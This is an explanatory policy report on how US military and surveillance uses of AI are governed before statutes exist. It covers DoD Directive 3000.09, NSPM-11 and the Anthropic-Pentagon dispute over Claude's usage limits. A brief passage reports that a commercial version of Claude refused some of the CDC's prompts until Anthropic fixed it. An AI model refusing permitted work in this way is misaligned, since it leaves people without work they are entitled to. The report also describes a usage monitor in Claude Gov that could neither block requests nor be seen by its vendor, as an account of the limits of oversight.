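# Legislative lag in military AI and AI surveillance: who sets the rules in the interim

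## What legislative lag is and who can make rules meanwhile

Legislative lag is the time between the first use of a technology and the first statute written for it. Most new technologies have this lag. AI in weapons and surveillance is unusual because the government is the user, so the officials who would have to obey a future statute write many of the rules in the meantime. In the United States those rules come from internal policy at the Department of Defense (the Department of War in its own documents since September 2025), contracts with AI companies, court judgments, and guidance that agencies write for their staff. All of these are interim rules, meaning rules from any source that govern a use of AI before a statute exists.

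Autonomous weapons show how long the lag can last. The Pentagon issued its policy on them, DoD Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them without a person having to do anything more. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, lists the statutes on the subject. The earliest is a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, passed eleven years after the directive. It only requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days when the directive changes. Later acts added a yearly report on deployments and a notice of waivers. The eleven-year figure is approximate because senior officials have never publicly confirmed whether the United States has such weapons, so outsiders cannot date their first use.

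The lag is harder to see with dual-use AI, which is built for general or civilian purposes but can also be used for military, intelligence or policing purposes. The public uses Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, to write emails and software. According to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), US forces also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. As of April 21, 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July. Lawmakers were still fighting over the yearly defense bill in mid-November.

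Surveillance law has lagged in a similar way. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, when the number of analysts an agency had limited how many files it could read. A language model can sort through records on millions of people, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that existing surveillance law long predates that ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same complaint while refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI did reach a deal with the Pentagon, and in March 2026 it added a term that rules out "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. That limit was set in a contract, and the two parties could dispute what "intentionally" meant.

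### Why statutes come late, and the case for waiting

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the usual explanation for legislative lag the "pacing problem". In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he describes it as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He thinks legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower. Around 2006, for example, he sat in discussions about nanotechnology where some participants insisted that only binding law would be adequate, but in 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to the technology.

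Statutes can become outdated after they pass. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) includes the example of US ozone law. Congress tied the law's clean-up requirements to the ozone standard then in force, but the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard. A mismatch between the requirements and the standard was therefore foreseeable.

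Secrecy worsens the lag in defense because classification hides much of what legislators would regulate. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* adds that legislative committees have small staffs and limited expertise. AI creates a second layer of opacity, since even the officials using a model often can't tell why it made a recommendation.

Faster legislatures might not solve this problem, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge gave in 1980. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences well enough to know what to control. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that "its control is extremely difficult" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Chesterman (2023) takes it to mean that the real question about emerging technologies is when to regulate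 them, since regulation of some kind will come.

Collingridge had nuclear power and the automobile in mind, which took decades to become fixtures, but Claude took much less time. Anthropic struck its deal to work on classified military networks in late 2024. Jessica Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) describes Washington Post reporting that by March 2026 commanders depended on the model so heavily that officials were ready to use government powers to keep it if the company tried to withdraw it.

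The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of experience, counts civil aviation and even nuclear power among the successes. Their risks were hard to calculate, but they were confined to a limited number of facilities or standardized designs, run by competent operators who could build in redundant safeguards. The difficult cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, a description that fits general-purpose language models almost exactly. An autonomous missile is probably more like a reactor, since it has one main buyer and goes through formal testing. This suggests that lag will do more damage with dual-use AI than with purpose-built weapons.

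A serious counterargument is that waiting can avoid bad law. Gregory Dickinson (2026) makes it in *Law Proofing the Future*, using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as his example. Congress wrote the act in 1986 to target hackers breaking into government systems, then in 1996 extended it to practically any computer on the internet. Once office workers had computers, prosecutors could plausibly treat checking personal email at work, against the employer's policy, as a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not narrow the act until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, which involved a police officer who had searched a license plate database for personal reasons. Dickinson would rather let courts apply old, general law to new facts one dispute at a time.

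This argument is strong for consumer technology but weaker for military AI and surveillance. In Dickinson's account, courts work well because real opponents bring them known facts. Someone whose records an agency has secretly searched usually doesn't know it, and a person on a target list abroad is in no position to sue. When cases do reach court, judges tend to defer to the executive's judgment, especially on national security. Dickinson also worries about officials with wide discretion, but in this field waiting leaves that discretion with them. *Van Buren* is an example. After the ruling, an officer who misuses a database he has permission to open does not break the hacking statute, so stopping him is left largely to his department's own policy.

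*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2026) proposes reversing the default, so that the executive branch would need congressional approval before using advanced AI in its most abuse-prone functions. This would eliminate the lag for those uses, but Congress would first have to pass a statute.

### The law that already applies

The gap is partial because older law still applies when a government uses AI. In war, the law of armed conflict obliges forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage (the rule of proportionality). Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to review new weapons for legality, though the United States never ratified that protocol and reviews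 weapons under its own policy. At home, the Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures. FISA governs spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States, usually by requiring an order from a special court. Its Section 702, which covers spying on foreigners abroad, expires unless Congress renews it. Tillipman notes that the Fourth Amendment and FISA bind the government regardless of the terms of its contract with an AI company.

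The people who wrote these rules assumed human judgment and human limits. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and it is unclear how much weighing a commander can do when software proposes the target and there is a minute to accept it. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) treats this as an open question, and governments at the UN have spent about a decade debating whether autonomous weapons need new binding rules. The Fourth Amendment and FISA deal mainly with how the government obtains information. They put far fewer limits on what it may infer from information it already holds or has bought, and AI has made such inference easier. None of this older law specifies how often a model may be wrong before an officer must stop relying on it.

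Pentagon contracts repeatedly include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid, including the uses these gaps leave unregulated.

### Four ways to make a rule without a statute

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal directive | Department leadership | The department's own personnel | The chain of command | The department reissues or waives it; for Directive 3000.09 it must notify Congress |
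| Contract term | An agency and a company, by negotiation | Only the parties that signed | Either party, usually after the fact; the company also through technical controls | The parties renegotiate, or the government ends the contract |
| Court judgment | A judge or panel | The parties; appeals court rulings also bind lower courts | The winning party, through the court | Appeal, a later ruling or, unless it rests on the Constitution, a new statute |
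| Agency guidance | The agency | The agency's own staff | Supervisors and internal watchdogs; outsiders seldom | The agency rewrites or withdraws it, usually without public comment |

A directive has force inside the department, where disobedience can end a career, but almost none outside it. Pentagon leaders can also relax their own rule, as Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon for "urgent military need".

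Contract terms look firmer, though their strength depends on the kind of contract. The government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Under a standard federal contract, a company that objects to how the government uses its product generally has to keep performing during the dispute, and if it wins, it usually receives money. Many of the military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form outside the main procurement rules, under which the company has only the dispute rights it negotiated. A company that runs the model on its own servers may do better by blocking a use technically than by suing over it.

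Lawyers disagree about how much to expect from procurement contracts. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends governing through them because a buyer can write legal requirements into a system's design before deployment. Tillipman thinks procurement was never built to settle questions about surveillance or lethal force. Both can be right, because a purchase contract lets a government constrain a vendor much better than it lets a vendor constrain a government.

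A court can order the executive branch to stop an action, which no company or junior official can do. But it can act only when someone sues, and it rules only on the dispute in front of it. Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026 over the government's moves to shut it out of federal work. One court granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, and another refused interim relief on April 8. Congress could wait for the courts to finish, an option the Congressional Research Service has put to lawmakers, according to MeriTalk.

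Guidance is the easiest of the four to produce. Dickinson explains that agencies favor it because formal rulemaking has become so slow and so exposed to lawsuits that they avoid it, which reduces transparency. Voluntary and informal rules also have a poor record of follow-through. Marchant and a colleague examined 634 "soft law" programs for AI (guidelines, codes of conduct and similar measures without direct legal force) and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

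### Five questions about accountability

The quality of an interim rule does not determine how firm its basis is or how hard it is to remove. Five questions help in judging how accountable a rule's makers and users are.

1. Who wrote the rule, and who chose them? Voters elect Congress, and they elect the president who picks the defense secretary. Nobody elects a chief executive. Rozenshtein observes that the public wouldn't want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. He is no happier to leave the matter to whoever happens to be defense secretary.

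2. Can outsiders read it and learn of breaches? Anyone can read Directive 3000.09. In March 2026 OpenAI had published parts of its Pentagon agreement without the full text, so outsiders couldn't tell how the clauses worked together. Even a published rule does little if the conduct that it governs is classified.

3. Who can enforce it, and with what remedy? An order that stops a search or a strike is worth far more than a payment two years later, particularly when the payment goes to a software company and the harm fell on someone else.

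4. Who can change it, and how fast? OpenAI announced its deal on February 27, 2026 and had amended it by March 2, after protests from users and tech workers. The protesters got a tighter rule in days, but the parties could loosen it just as quickly. Legislation is slower to fix, and Rozenshtein argues that it alone survives a change of supplier or of president.

5. Whom and what does it cover? One company's refusal binds that company, and the government can shop elsewhere. Directive 3000.09 covers the whole department but leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A language model that suggests targets to a human officer is probably outside it.

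## DoD Directive 3000.09 and the approval of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is an order from the Pentagon's leaders to their own staff on how to develop, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21, 2012. No other country had published so detailed a policy on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's otherwise very critical *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). Kathleen Hicks, who held the same post under President Biden, signed the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on January 25, 2023.

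The Pentagon rewrote the directive when it did because it has to revise, extend or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the text, told reporters the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, went through the changes line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). He told Breaking Defense that the old text had required a review without explaining how to get one.

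Both versions aim to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders did not intend to attack. The department defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk to acceptable levels while still completing missions, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. Neither version bans any kind of weapon.

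### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself after launch. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that a person can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

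The US Navy has used a weapon that fits this last description since 1980. Phalanx is a large Gatling gun that protects ships, and a sailor normally controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the sailor switches it to automatic and it engages them by itself (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The Pentagon talks openly about Phalanx but is silent about weapons that would work without this kind of supervision.

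The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator can therefore send a semi-autonomous weapon after that formation, but a weapon sent to attack any tank it comes across is autonomous.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. In 2018 the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon.

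Horowitz argues that a weapon can meet the standard even if nobody can overrule it after launch. His example is a missile that a pilot fires where jamming has cut off communications, and that uses image-recognition software to find a target. It meets the standard, in his reading, because a commander authorized the use of force and a pilot decided to fire. He extends the argument to a future drone aircraft with orders to hunt enemy bombers, where the accountable human is the commander who approved the mission. He finds an autonomous tank much harder to imagine because ground combat is so cluttered and varied, and he expects that it would need close human oversight.

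In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Pentagon has no such rule. Horowitz had pointed out a year earlier that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive, and that his office left them out on purpose.

People also misread the directive as stricter than it is. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an army colonel in charge of counter-drone technology who thought the policy forbade him to use autonomy. His uses were legal under the directive and exempt from its extra review.

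### The senior review, step by step

All weapons go through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing and legal checks. The directive adds a review by senior officials for autonomous weapons, with four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment ("materiel")
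- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

For everything else the process runs as follows.

1. The military service or command that wants the weapon works out whether it needs the review. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of staff from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. The group gives this advice only on request. If the sponsor treats the weapon as exempt, purchasing guidance is supposed to make it write down that determination.

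2. Before formal development, three officials must approve: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

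3. Before fielding, three officials must approve again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research one. At this stage plans are no longer enough. The sponsor needs test results, trained operators, a way to monitor the weapon in use, proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and a completed legal review.

4. If the sponsor later changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments or targets so much that the old approval no longer fits, both reviews start over.

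The directive does not restrict research, prototypes and experiments, because they come before the first review. But its definition of fielding covers any weapon the military makes available for operational use, even one from a prototyping effort, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon in combat an experiment.

Any one of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive all of these requirements for "urgent military need", a term the directive's glossary does not define.

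Unlike the review, the testing requirements also cover semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. The services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behavior. After the first round of operational testing, they must test any further changes to check that critical safety features haven't been degraded. This would be a heavy obligation for a weapon whose AI software changes every few weeks, if the services took it seriously.

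### A loitering munition in the flowchart

The 2023 directive has a one-page flowchart with four questions for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The questions would apply, for example, to a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. A soldier could launch one toward a square on the map, set to attack any tank that its software recognizes, with nobody confirming the target.

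An earlier approval does not cover the weapon, because it is a new design. The military also will not use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the soldier has chosen a place and a type of target rather than a specific target group.

The weapon does not count as an operator-supervised defense of a base or crewed platform against a sudden or massed attack, because it is used offensively and nobody is supervising it.

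Is it defending drones or other uncrewed vehicles? No.

Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No, since it explodes.

The munition fits none of the directive's four exemptions, so it would need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Its sponsor would have to show that it stays within its assigned area and time limit, and that it breaks off the attack or asks the operator for input if it can't. The three reviewing officials would also want to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank and how it responds to enemy decoys.

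If the munition instead sent back video, and the soldier picked out one tank on the screen for it to chase even if the radio link failed, it would be semi-autonomous. It would not need the senior review, but the human judgment standard and the testing duties would still apply. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, worked in roughly this way, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

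The two munitions could have the same airframe, camera and recognition software. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can reportedly find and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The directive classifies weapons by intended use, so a weapon like that might count as semi-autonomous even though it is capable of acting autonomously. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption. That rule will be hardest to follow when an enemy jams the video link and the software could continue without it.

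### How many weapons have gone through review

A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo the directive's senior review. Breaking Defense noted that either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or the deputy secretary had waived it for those that did.

Since the Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023, it has stopped answering questions about its reviews. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson told DefenseScoop the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and gave no reason. In August 2023 a senior official working on autonomy did tell the outlet "We have started that process", but said the details were classified. There is no public figure for reviews after 2019, and none for approvals, refusals or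 waivers.

Congress may know more, because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 introduced waiver notices. According to ETO, which tracks AI legislation, each notice is due within 30 days and must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last. The notice may include a classified annex.

Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the United States did not appear to authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. If that is right, it's hard to credit the review. Horowitz thinks myths about the directive have held autonomous weapons back, because people inside the Pentagon fear a ban that doesn't exist. The colonel with the counter-drone program is an example. Misunderstandings of the directive may have stopped more weapons than actual refusals have.

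### What changed in 2023, and who objected

Most of the 2023 changes are clarifications, but several moved the boundary of the senior review.

| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for exempt defensive weapons | Anything except people | Equipment only |
| Where an exempt defensive weapon can be | At the base or aboard the platform it defends | Also elsewhere on a network |
| Weapons defending drones | Needed review | Exempt if an operator supervises and the target is equipment |
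| Semi-autonomous drone that loses contact | Must not choose new targets | No separate rule, but a drone with an intended autonomous mode needs review |
| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | Has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |

The exemption for defending drones is the loosest of these. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as protecting the drone. He imagined a robot dog carrying supplies, with an autonomous cannon for self-defense, wandering up to a formation of tanks. It could open fire without senior approval as long as it didn't target humans, though tanks usually have crews inside.

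The networked exemption has a similar problem. The supervisor may now be miles from the weapon, and Breaking Defense noted that if the network fails, the weapon may still fire with nobody able to see what it is doing. That could save lives in a missile attack that begins with jamming, but it could also get people killed, as when Patriot air defense launchers fired in error in 2003.

Beyond the exemptions, Human Rights Watch objected that the directive allows weapons that target people if senior officials approve them, and that even this approval requirement can be waived. It also objected that the directive does not define an "appropriate" level of human judgment or specify who decides what is appropriate. It criticized two changes to the wording as well. The 2023 text replaced the 2012 commitment to "ensure" that weapons will work with a commitment to "sufficient confidence" that they will,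 and it dropped several references to "control", the word that many other governments want at the center of a treaty.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Human Rights Watch raised the Pentagon's replacement of "shall" with "will" throughout as a possible weakening, but the department's style guide tells writers not to use "shall". The group also worried that the new definition of an unintended engagement left out harm to bystanders. That worry looks mistaken, because the full definition includes unacceptable collateral damage. The complaint about the removal of "control" is more serious. A Pentagon official said that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was cleaner to keep only judgment. But the change also removed the 2012 text's explicit reference to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties, and the new text refers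 only to their interfering with it.

Horowitz argues against requiring "meaningful human control" because ordinary weapons would fail the test. Nobody supervises a precision-guided missile in its last seconds, and unguided bombs get even less supervision. He also argues that the review requires only what should be demonstrated for any weapon, that it works and that forces can use it legally. A weapon that could not be used in compliance with the law of war would fail the legal review.

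He is probably right about the missile. But if the review only repeats existing requirements, its main addition is that three senior people must examine the weapon and sign off on it. The value of that depends on whether they actually do so, which makes Human Rights Watch's demand for transparency hard to argue against. The two sides largely agree on what the directive does. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Horowitz would agree, but he considers it a strength that the policy both enables and checks autonomous weapons.

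### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. He gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes faster adoption of AI and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

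The memorandum's second part concerns AI suppliers. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers. The Arms Control Association discusses this order alongside the Pentagon's punitive actions earlier in the year against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards on the military's use of Claude. A company that switched off a feature to enforce its usage policy would now be acting against an explicit presidential policy.

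A company can lose its contract for departing from the policy in Trump's memorandum, but the memorandum also limits the government. It forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. However, a citizen who thinks an agency has departed from the policy cannot sue under the memorandum, because its last section states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States.

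Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the timetable within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he warned that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a badly tested weapon into such an incident so that an ally would close its bases to US forces. He asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Pentagon staff were already hurrying to meet the deadline. When NOTUS spoke to Gallego the week after he sent the letter, he had not received a reply.

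Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons whatever the new text said. He thought Congress should use the opportunity to write the human role into law. The Senate's draft defense bill had some such provisions. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, doubted that any policy would last, since a new one might be outdated in six months. His concern supports reviewing the policy every year, though each review would also be a chance to loosen it.

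The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. As of December 5, the January 2023 text was still the latest public version of the directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update and kept it internal. Both earlier versions were public from the start, so withholding a new one would break with past practice. The defense committees should know which happened, since the secretary must notify them of any change.

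### Should software count as a weapon?

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 show how the update could change the definitions. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon still looks for autonomy in the drone or the missile, while the important decisions are moving into the software that commands them. This software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike. Bondar and Mande want the term "autonomous weapon system" to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software directing the force.

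Just Security's article recommends keeping the existing categories and defining them more precisely. Its main example is a swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one. The swarm started out semi-autonomous because the original formation was a specific target group. If it now searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doing something very close to what the loitering munition did in the flowchart, without any senior review. The article recommends that the Pentagon state how tightly bound a target group must be.

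The CSIS proposal would cover more than the directive, which now excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". But it would still leave out software that suggests targets if a person approves each one, because the software would not have engaged anything without human intervention. That gap matters more at present. NOTUS reported that Claude had reportedly helped to orchestrate a thousand attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. Bondar and Mande also write that the proposal would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is broader than the definition they propose. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two, and the broader one would cover a great deal of targeting software.

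Bondar and Mande want the United States to field autonomous systems sooner, and they call indefinite caution "not a neutral posture" given what Russia is learning in Ukraine. The Just Security article focuses more on letting the public and Congress follow the argument. Its fix is more urgent because ordinary drones can already raise the scattered-tanks problem, but the Pentagon could adopt both.

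### A new command and a smaller test office

While the directive waits, Hegseth is building an organization to use autonomous weapons in large numbers. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he had ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems, who would report directly to the department's top leadership. On September 30, he announced in a speech at Quantico an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). It would build on a year of heavy spending plans. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was set up in late 2025 with $225 million, and the fiscal 2027 budget request for it was about $54 billion, according to CSIS.

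Vincent (2026) reported on a November 30 memo in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new unified combatant command needs a statute, but under the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The executive branch would then create most of the command before Congress legislates.

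Directive 3000.09 would bind the new command, since it applies to every part of the Pentagon. But the command is seeking its own purchasing powers, and the 2023 text makes the military services, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for submitting weapons for review. An update would probably need to add the new command to that list, because otherwise it might be unclear who must submit its weapons to the three officials.

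In late May 2025 Hegseth ordered a staff cut of more than half at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees how the military tests weapons under combat-like conditions. Under Directive 3000.09 the office develops the testing standards for autonomous weapons, evaluates whether those under its oversight have met them, approves test plans for major programs and has a seat on the working group. Hegseth called some of its work "redundant" and a drag on getting weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

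A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) about the reorganization cites a June 2025 USNI News report that the office's budget would fall by 80 percent. The administration has reportedly proposed a cut of about two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Congress decides the final amount, so it can act here without passing a new AI law.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the reorganization in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which partly supports Hegseth's case, but had left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. The reorganization did not amend Directive 3000.09. The services still have to test their weapons, but fewer people outside the services can tell whether they did it properly.

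### The five questions

Pentagon officials wrote the directive, working for a deputy secretary whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. There was no vote on the text, and Human Rights Watch and other groups got a briefing on the 2023 version five days after it took effect.

The directive is public, which gives it an advantage over a contract or a classified memo, but outsiders may still be unable to learn of a breach. An outsider who suspected that a service had wrongly treated a weapon as exempt would need the sponsor's written determination to check, and the directive does not require its release.

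To enforce the directive, the three reviewers can refuse to approve a weapon, and a commander can discipline an operator. The directive gives no remedy to a civilian injured by a badly tested weapon or to the family of a soldier killed by friendly fire. Congress can withhold funding if its members learn of the problem in time.

The deputy secretary of defense signed both versions of the directive and can sign another. The first substantive revision took ten years. A president ordered the second to be finished within 90 days, and a waiver could be faster than either revision.

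Human Rights Watch notes that Directive 3000.09 does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones, and that no policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control. When the United States sells autonomous weapons abroad, it uses the ordinary export process, and the buyer decides how much human judgment is appropriate.

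## Anthropic's two usage limits and the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, and no American statute forbids them. Until early 2026, however, Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do with its model Claude, barred the Pentagon outright from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build AI tools for the department. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI signed similar agreements.

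Much of what outsiders know about these limits comes from a lawsuit. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, dated August 27, sets out the history of the agreement, and the parties disputed only a few of the facts in it.

### A rule that its author could not enforce

Anthropic's usage policy was already looser for the military than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance stayed in force. They didn't seem to worry the Pentagon's security staff, who gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

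Those two limits were purely contractual. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Once the company had supplied Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, it could not read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

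A breach would therefore have come to light only if someone inside the Pentagon or at a contractor had reported it. Bloomberg later asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The strike would not have breached either limit if a person had chosen the target. But if Anthropic can't find out whether its tools were used in such a strike, it can't detect a breach either.

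A model's training can also limit its use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government's lawyers raised this repeatedly in court, but it involved a different version of the model and neither of the two usage limits.

The Intercept sued for the 2025 agreements under the Freedom of Information Act and got more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to help refine models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, thinks this commitment casts doubt on the limits the companies say they set. The phrase covers more than weapons, so it does not show that Anthropic broke its own policy, but the company had agreed to work very close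 to a use it had barred.

### The memo of January 9

The Pentagon was already pushing Anthropic to drop the limits in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff AI models. Officials told the company to remove every usage restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

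Hegseth then extended the demand to every supplier. In a January 9 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

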